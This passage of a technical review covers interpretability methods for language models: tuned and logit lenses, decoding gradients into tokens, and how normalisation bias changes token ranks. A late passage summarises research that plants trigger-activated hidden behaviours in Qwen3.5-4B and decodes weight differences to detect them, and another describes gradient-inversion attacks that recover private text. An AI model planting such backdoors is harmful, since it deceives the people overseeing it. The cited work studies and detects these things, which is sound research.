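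Some vectors stay unreadable even with a trained lens. *LatentLens* (2026) tried the tuned lens on the hidden states of image patches in language models that accept images. The lens raised the share of interpretable readouts by 1.8 percentage points in one model and lowered it in three others. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tried a lens that could only rescale each coordinate separately on function vectors, which make a model carry out a task, such as translation, when added to its hidden state. The largest improvement was in Mistral, where the share of top tokens that matched a correct answer rose from 3.4% to 5.3%. The paper argues that this lens's failure is stronger evidence than a full tuned lens's failure would be. That seems backwards to me, because a lens that can't rotate vectors gives little evidence about whether the answer is present in rotated form.

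### Linear shortcuts

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, developed a similar method at about the same time. They also fit one matrix per layer, but by linear regression, choosing the A that minimises

the sum over examples of ‖A h_l − h_L‖²

where h_L is the last hidden state. There is no bias term, and the vocabulary plays no part in the fitting. Regression treats an error in any coordinate of h_L as equally bad, even one that W_U hardly uses, while the tuned lens only has to get the probabilities right. In return, regression needs much less computing. Yom Din and colleagues used 9,000 Wikipedia sentences with one random position from each.

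They then checked how often the top token decoded from a layer matched the model's final top token. In the 48-layer GPT-2, the match rate with the matrix was 28% to 45% in early layers, and up to layer 44 it was more than 20 percentage points higher than without the matrix. The gains were larger in BERT, a model that fills in masked words, where decoding the first ten layers directly almost never worked. They also read BERT's top five tokens at every layer for 50 sentences, and judged that 85% fitted the sentence when decoded with the matrix, compared with 53% without it.

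### Do early layers guess frequent tokens?

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues used the tuned lens to study what early layers predict. They ran four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens in more than 75% of cases, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced roughly 80% of these early choices. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models start with a statistical guess, because they have little context to go on, and then refine it.

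The logit lens shows the opposite, ranking rare tokens first in the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing there, since nearly all tokens in a vocabulary are rare and a meaningless list will mostly contain rare ones. That is plausible, but the tuned lens could itself be producing the frequent tokens, and Gupta and colleagues ran two checks for this.

The first check was to average each token's probability over many passages. At early layers, the tuned lens's averages matched those of the final layer, so the lens doesn't give frequent tokens too much probability overall. But a lens could pass this check and still put the same frequent token first every time. A lens that ignored the hidden state and always output the same distribution would have the lowest training loss when that distribution equaled the average of the model's final predictions, so it would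 pass perfectly.

For the second check, they trained a new lens with the weight of "the" in the loss reduced to a thousandth of its usual value. "The" was still the second most common top token in the early layers. This is good evidence that the result wasn't caused by KL divergence giving frequent tokens too much influence during training. But the new lens still had a learned bias b_l, so the experiment doesn't show whether "the" comes from the hidden state or from the bias.

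A lens that predicts frequent tokens when the state contains little usable information would do so mostly in early layers, where the state contains the least. A fault in the lens therefore need not appear at every layer, although Gupta and colleagues also argue that it should because every translator has the same training objective.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested the bias by comparing a tuned lens trained on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the logit lens. They numbered the layers from 0 to 100 by percentage of the model's depth. In layers 0 to 33, the two lenses' vectors for the same token had a cosine of about 0.9, so A_l barely changed their directions. Removing b_l reduced the divergence between the two lenses' predictions to nearly zero. The tuned lens's advantage in these layers therefore came from b_l, which is the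 same for every input.

The two-number example shows how this can happen. If A_l stays the identity and b_l is (20, 0), the state (1, 4) becomes (21, 4), with dot products of 46 for "Barcelona" and 33 for "Madrid". The state (4, 1) becomes (24, 1), with dot products of 49 and 27. "Barcelona" has the higher score both times because the bias is so much larger than the state.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* notes that a bias term can align the coordinates of two layers or encode which outputs are common in general, and that nobody has a good way to separate these two effects. Removing b_l doesn't separate them either, but it shows where the lens's advantage comes from, which neither of Gupta and colleagues' checks can do.

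Gurnee and colleagues go further and say that the lens ignores the input in these layers, which slightly overstates their result. The state still enters the sum and can change the output wherever the bias gives two tokens similar scores. The result also comes from only one model. And because every translator starts at the identity and weight decay penalizes moving far from it, a better matrix could exist even when A_l stays near the identity.

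Early layers in other models do seem to contain some usable information about the next token, though perhaps not much. Yom Din and colleagues' match rate of at least 28% in GPT-2 is hard to explain with a fixed guess, because no single token makes up close to that share of predictions. In *Darkness Visible*, the 3.5% at the embedding is about what always guessing "the" would achieve, but the 9.0% after the first layer is probably too high for that. The 75% figure therefore probably overstates how much the model itself is guessing. Repeating the count in Gupta and colleagues' four models with b_l removed would show how much of that figure depends on the bias.

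The same doubt applies to another of their results. When the model's final prediction is a determiner such as "the", that word first reaches rank 1 at around layer 5 on average, compared with around layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. They take this as evidence that easy words need fewer layers. But a lens that ranks "the" first by default will also rank it first in early layers when it is the model's final prediction.

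Gupta and colleagues' work on multiple-choice questions is better supported, because they checked it without the lens. The lens results suggested that models first gather the permitted answers, such as A to D, and choose among them in later layers. To test this, they copied a hidden state from a sentiment question, where the options were "positive" and "negative", into a run on an A-to-D question. The model still answered with a letter when the state was copied at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was copied at a later one. In three of the four models, the switch came at about the layer the lens had indicated, but in Llama 3 8B it did not.

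### Skipping to the answer

In the middle layers the tuned lens has a different problem. Because it is trained to match the model's final output, it can show the answer instead of the intermediate steps. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts, the model must identify Mars from a description before it can give the planet's colour. The tuned lens ranks "red" first from layer 38 onwards. The logit lens shows fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, and above it "Mars" and then "red". The J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues built from averaged gradients, shows "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn.

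Suppose the model's final prediction gives "red" a probability of 0.9, and the state at layer 40 represents both Mars and the fact that the question is about colour. A lens that split the 0.9 evenly between "Mars" and "red" would describe the state fairly well, but its training loss would be 0.9 × log 2 (about 0.62) higher than if it put the whole 0.9 on "red". Training therefore favours a translator that turns signs of Mars and colour into "red", even if the model only makes that step many layers later. If the trained lens shows "red" at layer 38, a linear map can predict the answer from that layer's state, but the model may not have reached the answer yet.

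The same thing happened on other prompts. When Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the other two lenses showed "nine" and then "seven". The tuned lens gave the next letter on the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, and whitespace on a poem and on a face drawn in text characters. The intermediate concepts sometimes appeared lower in the tuned lens's lists, so tracking a chosen token's rank will catch some concepts that looking only at the top token misses.

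Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. They counted how often the concept appeared near the top of each lens's token list at any layer. The tuned lens did worse than the logit lens overall, and it ranked almost none of the concepts near the top on the word association and poetry sets, where the next token at the chosen position is a full stop or a line break. But it predicted the model's output better than the other two lenses at every depth. The researchers were promoting their own lens and chose prompts that suit it, but this doesn't explain why the tuned lens did worse than the logit lens.

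*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that the tuned lens was worse than the logit lens for choosing where to steer Gemma-2-2B. It used each lens to choose the layer where adding a steering vector would change the output most, then compared that choice with the best of all 26 layers. The layer chosen with the logit lens was the best, or nearly as good, for four of five kinds of task. With the tuned lens, this was true only for geography. For analogies, the tuned lens led to layer 21 instead of 24, and steering there had 8% of the best layer's effect. A steering vector passes through the model's own remaining layers and W_U, not through the tuned lens's translator, so a layer that is readable only after translation may be a poor place to add one.

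## Which tokens does a backpropagated gradient point to?

The tokens a gradient vector decodes to are easy to predict at the top of the model, because the gradient there is a sum of unembedding vectors with known weights. With −log p(target) as the loss, the target token has a large negative weight and usually comes last in the decoded list. Katz and colleagues found that in GPT-2 and Llama2-7B, the target token stays at or near the bottom of the list in most layers below.

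### The gradient at the top of the model

Let x be the final state at "for" after normalisation, so that the logits are W_U · x. The derivative of the loss with respect to token k's logit is p(k), minus 1 if k is the target, and a small change in x changes that logit by the dot product of the change with u_k, the token's unembedding vector. The chain rule then gives

gradient = (sum over all tokens k of p(k) · u_k) − u_target

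This is the average unembedding vector, weighted by the model's predictions, minus the target's own vector.

Suppose the model gives "Barcelona" a probability of 0.6, "Madrid" 0.3 and "Paris" 0.1, and the target is "Paris". Then

gradient = 0.6 · u_Barcelona + 0.3 · u_Madrid − 0.9 · u_Paris

The weights always add up to zero, so the target's weight is equal in size to all the others combined. Katz and colleagues say that the target's vector dominates the sum, which is right when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, but less so when it is confident in one other token. If "Barcelona" had a probability of 0.95 and "Paris", the target, had 0.01, their weights would be 0.95 and −0.99, and the gradient would point towards "Barcelona" almost as strongly as it points away from "Paris".

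To decode the gradient, take the dot product with each unembedding vector. If the three vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the gradient is (0.6, 0.3, −0.9) and the scores are the same three numbers:

| Token | Weight | Score of the gradient | Score with the sign flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barcelona" | +0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| "Madrid" | +0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| "Paris" | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 |

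"Paris" comes last, and flipping the gradient's sign puts it first. Training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, so the flipped list describes what a training step adds. For this reason, Katz and colleagues' gradient heatmaps show the lowest-ranked token in each cell instead of the highest.

The list of tokens depends on the choice of loss. If a researcher differentiates the target's logit instead, the gradient is just u_target, so the target usually comes first without flipping the sign, and the model's own predictions don't affect the list.

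*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same derivation to train a model that accepts images. It adds an extra loss, −log p(object), at the image patches that show the object. By the formula above, each training step moves a patch's last hidden state towards the object's unembedding vector. The trained model's logit-lens maps then show the object more sharply.

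The formula goes back only as far as the normalised state. Katz and colleagues' theory also leaves out the step back through the final normalisation, but their experiments include it.

### How the target reaches lower layers

As the gradient moves down the residual stream, each layer only adds a correction to it. The gradient at layer 1 therefore still includes the vector from the top, with its −0.9 · u_Paris, as one of its terms. But the algebra doesn't limit the size of the corrections, so experiments are needed to find out whether "Paris" still ranks last at layer 1.

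This direct path exists only at "for", where the model makes the prediction. The gradient reaches "Messi" only through attention, which multiplies it by the transposes of a head's output and value matrices. These matrices can turn the gradient in any direction, so there is less reason to expect "Paris" at the bottom of the list at "Messi".

### Weight gradients as sums of outer products

Training updates weights, not hidden states, so Katz and colleagues needed a way to decode the gradient of a weight matrix. In GPT-2 medium, the first matrix of each MLP has 1,024 × 4,096 entries, about 4 million. Decoding its gradient neuron by neuron would produce 4,096 lists of tokens.

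There is a shortcut. If a matrix W turns an input x into an output z = xW, and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to z, then the gradient with respect to W is the outer product

xᵀδ

whose entry in row i and column j is x_i · δ_j. For x = (1, 2) and δ = (3, −1), the rows are (3, −1) and (6, −2). Every row is a multiple of δ and every column is a multiple of x, so this is a matrix of rank 1.

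A prompt with n tokens uses the same matrix n times, once per position, and the contributions add up:

gradient of W = sum over positions i of x_iᵀδ_i

A sum of n rank-1 matrices has rank at most n (Katz and colleagues' first lemma), so six pairs of vectors describe all 4 million numbers in the gradient matrix for the Messi prompt. The rank is lower than n if some x_i or δ_i are linear combinations of the others. In the last layer's MLP, the rank is 1 because the gradient there is zero at every position except the last.

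The lemma is about the gradient, which can differ in rank from the step an optimiser takes. Plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient, so its step has the same rank. Adam, the optimiser used in most language-model training, rescales each entry of the matrix separately, which generally changes the rank.

Privacy research independently supports the outer-product form. In federated learning, people train a shared model by sending a server gradients instead of their data. *DAGER* (2024) describes an attack that recovers the text from those gradients. Because the gradient of an attention matrix is a sum of outer products, its columns span a space that contains the inputs x_i, if the batch has fewer tokens than the hidden state has dimensions and the δ_i are linearly independent. The attacker tries every vocabulary token at every position and keeps those whose embedding lies in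 that space, then uses the next layer's gradient to put the tokens in order. On GPT-2, Llama-2 and BERT, the attack recovered batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) lists several later attacks that also use the gradient's low rank, including one that combines several layers and works better when noise is added for privacy.

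### Imprint and shift

An MLP has two matrices. In the outer products that make up each matrix's gradient, only one of the two vectors has the length of a hidden state. This is the input x_i for the first matrix and the gradient vector δ_i for the second. Katz and colleagues decode these vectors into tokens.

In the first matrix, each neuron has a column of weights that the model compares with the input by a dot product. A training step with learning rate η changes neuron j's column by

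−η · δ[j] · x

so every neuron gains or loses a copy of the input, scaled by its own entry of δ. If the model runs again on the same input, the neuron's value before the nonlinear function changes by −η · δ[j] · ‖x‖². Neurons whose activation lowers the loss become more active, and the others less. Katz and colleagues call this the imprint.

In the second matrix, each neuron has a row that the model multiplies by the neuron's activation a[j] and adds to the hidden state. The step changes this row by

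−η · a[j] · δ

On the same activations, the MLP's output then changes by a total of −η · ‖a‖² · δ. Since δ contains the target's unembedding vector with a negative weight, the output moves towards the target. The paper calls this the shift.

With the earlier gradient of (0.6, 0.3, −0.9), a learning rate of 0.1 and an activation of 2, a neuron's row changes by (−0.12, −0.06, 0.18). The neuron's contribution to the hidden state changes by twice that, including 0.36 in the direction of "Paris". GPT-2's nonlinear function can return small negative values. If a neuron's activation is −0.1, its row changes by (0.006, 0.003, −0.009), which points away from "Paris". But because the model multiplies the row by a negative activation, the neuron's contribution still moves towards "Paris".

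The algebra is exact for one position and one matrix at a time. In a real update, the change to the output at "for" also includes the gradient vectors of the other five positions, each scaled by how similar the MLP's activations at that position are to those at "for". When a step updates all layers, the input to this MLP changes too.

Imprint and shift hold for any pair of matrices trained by gradient descent, in any layer and whether or not the vectors are readable. Whether δ in a middle layer still decodes to the target needs testing.

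### What the gradients decoded to

In their 2024 paper, Katz and colleagues used 100 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each factual prompt with a false answer for the model to learn. For each prompt, they ran one backward pass with the false answer as the target, in GPT-2 models of several sizes and in Llama2-7B.

Outside the last layer, the rank of the first MLP matrix's gradient equalled the number of tokens in the prompt more than 98.5% of the time. In the remaining cases, it was usually one or two lower. The lemma is already proven, so this result mainly shows that the vectors at different positions are nearly always linearly independent.

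For the Messi prompt in GPT-2 medium, with "Paris" as the target, the vectors at layer 14 decoded as follows:

| Position | Top tokens of the input x | Lowest tokens of the gradient δ | Length of δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "L" | comma, "the" | "Paris", "ienne" | 0.029 |
| "ion" | "fall", "fish", "wood" | "France", "ée", "É" | 0.035 |
| "el" | "Cruz", "McC", "Esp" | "Libyan", "Libya", "France" | 0.067 |
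| "Messi" | "Jr", "Junior", "Sr" | "vu", "igmat", "tain" | 0.165 |
| "plays" | "football", "golf", "alongside" | "Paris", "hotels", "Merit" | 0.026 |
| "for" | "Team", "team", "a" | "Paris", "Copenhagen" | 0.165 |

At "for", a training step imprints on the first matrix a vector that decodes to "team", and shifts the second matrix towards "Paris". Katz and colleagues also decoded the gradients of all 4,096 neurons in the second matrix. The largest gradients matched the vector at "for" almost exactly, except that their sign flipped with the sign of the neuron's activation. The smallest gradients decoded to the same tokens as a vector of zeros.

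The gradient at "Messi" is as long as the one at "for", but it decodes to word fragments. This matters because updates at the subject make up a large part of the total. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, long gradient vectors occurred mainly at the subject's tokens in the first layers and at the last token around the second quarter of the layers. Nearly all the others had a length close to zero. For example, with "Ipod Nano, developed by" and the target "BMW", the longest were at "Pod". Katz and colleagues suggest that changes there alter what attention later copies from the subject. So "shifted towards the target" describes the updates at the last token well, but it is less certain that it describes those at the subject.

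Katz and colleagues tracked the target token's rank at every layer. At the last token, the target ranked among the lowest in the vocabulary in most layers of GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 XL and Llama2-7B, though its rank was less extreme in the first few layers. At other positions it generally ranked low too, but with more exceptions. Some exceptions occur because the gradient vector is so short that the final normalisation's bias determines the ranking.

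Katz and colleagues show how the list changes with depth in GPT-2 XL, printing every second layer for the prompt "Pikachu is a type of" with the target "music". At "of", "music" is the lowest token in every printed layer from 8 upwards except layer 10. In layers 0 to 6, the lowest tokens are fragments such as "tick". The top token is "Pokemon" or "Pokémon" in the highest layers, "warrior" and "Avatar" further down, and "mammals" around layer 20. The target is therefore readable through most of the model, while the tokens that the update would make less likely change from the model's answer to loosely related words in lower layers. The fragments in the first layers may mean that the gradient no longer encodes the target there, or that W_U is the wrong decoder for those layers, as it often is for hidden states. Katz and colleagues do not determine which explanation is correct.

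The model's original answer, which has a positive weight in the formula, ranked near the top in the last layers, but less consistently than the target ranked near the bottom. One likely reason is that the models got about 84% of the prompts wrong, mostly by predicting words such as "a" or "the". When no single answer has a high probability, none has a large positive weight in the gradient.

### Why the target isn't always last

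In two of the Llama2-7B examples, the target ranks near the bottom but not last. For "Eddy Cue is employed by", the target "BBC" ranks third from last at the final token, and an empty token ranks last. "BBC" does rank last at "ue" and "is" in several middle layers. For the Messi prompt, the target "Paris" ranks second from last, again above the empty token. The top-ranked token is as expected in both cases, "Apple" for the first prompt and "Barcelona" for the second.

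The prediction that the target comes last assumes that all unembedding vectors have about the same length and are unrelated to each other. Without this assumption, the score of a token j is

score(j) = (sum over k of p(k) · u_j · u_k) − u_j · u_target

A fourth token in the worked example could have a probability of almost zero and the unembedding vector (0, 0, 2), which is parallel to that of "Paris" but twice as long. Its score would be −1.8, lower than the −0.9 of "Paris". If its vector were instead (−0.6, 0, 0.8), the same length as those of the original three tokens, its score would still be lower than that of "Paris", at −1.08, because the vector points partly towards "Paris" and partly away from "Barcelona". Either length or direction could explain the empty token in Llama2-7B, though Katz and colleagues don't report measuring its unembedding vector.

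They expected similarities between related tokens to make the target stand out more, but the formula suggests that these similarities can make it stand out less. For example, suppose that the dot product of the vectors for "Paris" and "Barcelona" is 0.5 instead of 0, since both are European cities. The score of "Paris" then rises from −0.9 to −0.6, and that of "Barcelona" falls from 0.6 to 0.15, which puts "Madrid" at the top with 0.3. The top token of a decoded gradient therefore needn't be the model's own prediction.

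*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) shows how strong these similarities are in real models. The gradient with respect to the logits has one number per vocabulary token, and W_U compresses it to the much smaller size of the hidden state. Godey and Artzi computed the part of the gradient that remains after this compression in GPT-2 models, and read it as a list of tokens for the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907."

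The target always had the largest coefficient, but other tokens came close. When the target was "Wayne", spelling variants and fragments of the name had coefficients almost as large, followed by "Rooney" (Wayne Rooney is a footballer), "Bruce" and "Arkham" (from Batman), and "Detroit" (which has a suburb called Wayne). For "May", the other tokens included months, which make sense in this context, but also "Might", "Must", "Mayhem" and "Maya". For "1907", they were neighbouring years and a few unrelated fragments such as "metry". A gradient that decodes to "May" therefore also points to other tokens with similar unembedding vectors, whatever the sentence is about.

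Decoding with W_U probably mixes tokens even more than these lists show. Godey and Artzi's projection weights all the directions it keeps equally, but multiplying by W_U and its transpose amplifies the directions along which the unembedding vectors are largest.

They found the same pattern in larger models, up to Llama-3.1-70B. The target's coefficient kept its negative sign, the next five to ten coefficients shrank but still resembled the originals, and the thousands of small ones became noisier. Across five model families, the part that W_U removes has 95% to 99% of the length of the full logit gradient. The removed and surviving parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the surviving part has 14% to 31% of the full length. That agrees with the cosine of 0.1 to 0.3 that Godey and Artzi report between the gradient before and after this removal.

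They argue that this compression makes training less efficient. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, accepts the geometry but disputes the conclusion, because the part of the logit gradient that never reaches the hidden state still trains W_U. In a small model, removing that part from W_U's update raised the loss from 2.26 to 2.89. Murugan's models have at most about 2 million parameters, so it is still unclear whether the compression makes training less efficient at realistic sizes. The geometry matters for reading gradients because it makes a decoded gradient a blurred copy of the logit gradient, with the target as its clearest feature.

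### Editing a model without a backward pass

If the useful part of the gradient at the last token is the target's unembedding vector, it should be possible to skip the backward pass and use that vector directly. Katz and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 XL:

1. run the model once on the prompt
2. save x, the input to the second MLP matrix of one layer at the last token
3. add η · xᵀu_target to that matrix.

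They call the method forward pass shifting. It leaves out the other positions, the tokens the model predicted, and every correction from the layers above. They chose layer 35 and a learning rate of 0.24 after trying several values. They then edited 1,000 CounterFact prompts one at a time, and compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning of the same layer and with three established editing methods, ROME, MEMIT, and MEND.

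Efficacy is how often the edited model's top token is the new answer. The paraphrase score is how often this happens on reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score is accuracy on similar prompts whose answers should not change, so it should stay near its value before the edit.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.4% | 0.4% | 11.2% |
| Forward pass shifting | 99.4% | 41.6% | 6.0% |
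| Fine-tuning layer 35 | 100.0% | 46.1% | 5.6% |
| ROME | 99.4% | 71.9% | 10.9% |
| MEMIT | 79.4% | 40.7% | 11.0% |
| MEND | 71.4% | 17.6% | 7.7% |

The forward-pass edit does as well as ROME on the edited prompt but much worse on paraphrases, and the model loses almost half of its correct answers on neighbouring prompts. The edit does little harm to the model's general ability to predict text, since perplexity on Wikipedia rises only from 93.56 to 93.66.

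The comparison with fine-tuning is more informative about gradients than the one with ROME, because fine-tuning uses the real gradient. Its results are close to those of the forward-pass edit in all three columns, including the poor neighbourhood score. This supports the claim that at layer 35, most of the gradient's effect on these prompts comes from the target's unembedding vector.

The editing result is weaker evidence about how models store facts. Adding u_Paris to a late layer's output raises the logit of "Paris" almost directly, because the residual stream carries the vector to W_U. The edit would therefore have high efficacy even if the layer had nothing to do with knowledge of football clubs. The neighbourhood score is consistent with this explanation, since similar prompts produce a similar x and so trigger the same addition. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their results may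 not distinguish editing a fact from shifting an output, and they present the method as a case study.

### Later work

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists gradients as a third thing to decode into tokens, after activations and weights, and gives the Backward Lens as the representative work. Later studies have extended parts of the analysis, but those described here don't repeat the layer-by-layer measurements of target rank on newer models, so the evidence on target ranks below the top of the model still comes from GPT-2 and Llama2-7B.

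In *Reversed Attention*, Katz and Wolf (2024) derived the gradients of the attention matrices, which the Backward Lens had left aside. For each head, the backward pass computes a triangular table with a score for every pair of positions, the same shape as the head's attention weights. They gave GPT-2 small the prompt "Cherry tomato is a type of" with the target "tomato". In one of the heads with the highest scores, nearly all the weight was on one pair, and a training step would move the query at "of" and the key at "tomato" towards each other. They gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "I like Italy and France, I visited the city of" with the target "Florence". A training step would make the head with the largest scores overall attend more to "Italy" and less to "France". These tables show which prompt tokens a training step connects, so they complement the token lists but do not test them.

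The Backward Lens also assumes a trained model with fixed unembedding vectors. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) derives the first training steps of a transformer whose weights start at zero. Such a model gives all V tokens the same probability, so the gradient weights each token by 1/V, except the one that came next, which it weights by 1/V − 1. Summed over the training text, these gradients make the first update to the output matrix a table of how much more or less often each token follows another than it would if all tokens were equally likely. The probability-minus-target formula is the same as for the Messi prompt, but here the resulting token associations are those of the training text.

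*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) applies a similar readout at the input end of a network. A reward model scores a chatbot's answer, and a backward pass gives the gradient of that score with respect to each token's embedding. The method takes the dot product of this gradient with the vector of every token in the vocabulary, and uses the results to decide how much each token in the answer should count in training. The method doesn't require anyone to read these dot products as lists of tokens, so it doesn't show whether such lists would make sense to a person.

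In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) report the closest test of imprint and shift beyond a single edit. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to have hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on, then subtracted the original weights from the new ones. The difference is the sum of many training steps on many prompts. They extracted its main directions at each layer, for the matrices that write to the residual stream, and decoded them into tokens. With a refined version of the J-lens as the decoder, a word that named the hidden behaviour was among the top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. Decoding with W_U alone ranked the word lower in all 12. So a shift towards the trained output can still be readable after a whole fine-tuning run, but the logit lens isn't the best way to see it.

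They also looked at the matrices that read from the residual stream, where the imprint should be. They ranked every token by how strongly its internal representation matches the directions these matrices had learned to respond to. The trigger came first or second, except where the hidden behaviour dominated the training data. It ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. This is expected from the imprint, because a training step writes copies of the inputs into the first matrix whatever the target is.

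## How do normalisation choices change a token's rank?

Dividing a vector by its own size in the final normalisation normally affects only how confident the prediction looks. The gain and LayerNorm's mean subtraction and bias can all change which token ranks first. The bias distorts gradients more than hidden states, because many gradients are so short that the bias almost entirely determines the decoded list.

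### What reorders tokens

Without a bias, dividing the normalised vector by 2 halves every logit, which changes the probabilities but not the order of the tokens. Doubling the logits also preserves the order. With the earlier logits of 4, 3 and 2 for "Barcelona", "Madrid" and "Paris", it raises the probability of "Barcelona" from 0.67 to 0.87. Researchers can therefore ignore the division when tracking ranks, but not when comparing probabilities between layers.

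The gain scales each coordinate separately, so it can reorder tokens. Suppose the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "Barcelona" and (0, 1) for "Madrid", and the hidden state is (3, 2), whose root mean square is 2.55. RMSNorm with a gain of 1 gives "Barcelona" a score of 1.18 and "Madrid" 0.78, so "Barcelona" ranks first. With a gain of (0.5, 1), the scores are 0.59 and 0.78, so "Madrid" ranks first. The model applies its gain before every prediction, so a lens that omits it can rank tokens differently from the model.

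Subtracting the mean lowers each token's score by the mean times the sum of the entries in its unembedding vector. The two tokens above have the same sum, so they keep their order. The vectors from earlier sections, (2, 1) for "Barcelona" and (1, 3) for "Madrid", have different sums, 3 and 4. The state (3, 2) gives "Barcelona" a score of 8 and "Madrid" a score of 9. Subtracting the mean of 2.5 changes the state to (0.5, −0.5) and the scores to 0.5 and −1. "Madrid" therefore ranks first with RMSNorm and "Barcelona" with LayerNorm. In a pre-norm model with LayerNorm, every later step subtracts the mean before using the state, so if a readout keeps the mean, its ranking depends partly on something the model discards.

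### The bias adds the same ranking everywhere

Write x̂ for a vector after centring and division. The logits are then

W_U · (gain × x̂ + bias) = W_U · (gain × x̂) + W_U · bias

The last term gives every token a score that doesn't depend on the prompt, the layer or the position. In the example with the axes and a gain of 1, a bias of (0, 0.5) would raise the score of "Madrid" from 0.78 to 1.28 and put it first.

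In GPT-2, this fixed ranking mostly follows how common words are. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, took the dot product of the bias with each token's vector in GPT-2 small and found a rank correlation of 0.78 with the token's frequency in the training text. They then removed the bias from four sizes of GPT-2 and averaged each model's predictions over 5,000 passages. Without the bias, the models gave more probability to rare words and less to common ones. The table shows the KL divergence between these averages and the real word frequencies, and the models' perplexity.

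| GPT-2 size | Divergence with bias | Divergence without | Perplexity with bias | Perplexity without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| Large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

The effect is large in GPT-2 small and minor in the two biggest models, so a bias problem in one model may be negligible in another of the same family. Nobody has explained why the larger models rely on the bias less.

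Kobayashi and colleagues also argue that the hidden state doesn't contain the frequency information before the model adds the bias. Their evidence is that in the smaller BERT model, the hidden state and the bias are nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08. Random vectors of the same width would average about 0.03, so the hidden state does contain a little of the bias direction.

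For the logit lens, the bias matters most in early layers, where the rest of the readout carries the least information. In a 2026 test on GPT-2 small, the bias's token scores had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency. Across 60 prompts, the model's final prediction had a median rank at layer 0 of 43 with the bias and 910 without it, out of about 50,000 tokens. Rank 910 is still in the top 2% of the vocabulary, so the layer 0 state contributes some information, but most of what looked like an early guess came from the bias raising the scores of common tokens.

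The same test removed the bias from the J-lens, the readout built from averaged gradients. The median rank of the model's prediction at layer 0 went from 2,759 to 40,992. A random order would have given about 25,000, so the rest of the readout ranked the prediction worse than chance, and the bias had offset this.

Researchers should not always remove the bias. Common words really are more likely, and the perplexities above show that GPT-2 small depends on the bias to predict text. A lens without the bias also fails the basic check from the second section, because it no longer matches the model's output at the last layer. Showing readouts with and without the bias is safer. To compare readouts between two prompts or two layers, researchers can subtract one set of logits from the other, which cancels the bias exactly.

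That cancellation fails in comparisons between a model and its fine-tuned version. Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine-learning papers. The correlation between the bias's ranking and word frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, while the correlation with the original training text fell from 0.78 to 0.73. After fine-tuning, some of the new tokens in a readout may therefore come from the last step, even if the hidden state at layer 5 is identical.

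For the original logit lens plots in *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist took activations after the centring and division but before the gain and bias. Researchers now use a different formula. He also remarked that very early layers were as likely to show odd words such as "Garland" as plausible guesses made without context. Leaving out the bias makes rare words more likely to reach the top of the ranking, although the plots used the largest GPT-2, where the bias is weak.

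### Long unembedding vectors

The final normalisation rescales the vector being decoded but not the rows of W_U, which are the tokens' unembedding vectors. A token with a longer unembedding vector has scores that vary more, so it reaches both the top and the bottom of the list more often. If each token's scores follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a width proportional to the length of its unembedding vector, then a token whose vector is 20% longer than usual is more than four times as likely as an ordinary token to score above three of the ordinary token's standard deviations.

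Anthropic's J-lens study suggested that the model represents concepts in English by default, even when it is working in another language. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, raises a possible problem with this finding. It conjectures that English tokens may have longer unembedding vectors, perhaps because they are more common, which would favour them in any list of top tokens. The review gives no measurements of the lengths.

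Dividing each score by the length of the token's vector would test whether that length affects the token's rank. The resulting list shows which tokens the hidden state points towards. The model's real predictions use the undivided scores, so the tokens its output step would favour are those at the top of the ordinary list.

### Short gradients decode to the bias

For hidden states, the ε in LayerNorm's divisor, √(variance + ε), makes almost no difference. In Katz and colleagues' Messi example, the vectors entering the MLP at layer 14 of GPT-2 medium have lengths of 6.6 to 9.5, and ε changes the result by about 0.01%. Gradients at the same layer can be thousands of times shorter.

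The size of the effect depends on the width of the model and on ε. The GPT-2 documentation from Hugging Face, the company whose GPT-2 code Katz and colleagues used, gives a default ε of 0.00001. A configuration file on Hugging Face for a model derived from GPT-2 medium has the same value and a width of 1,024. For a vector v with a mean of zero, the length after division is

‖v‖ / √(‖v‖²/1,024 + 0.00001)

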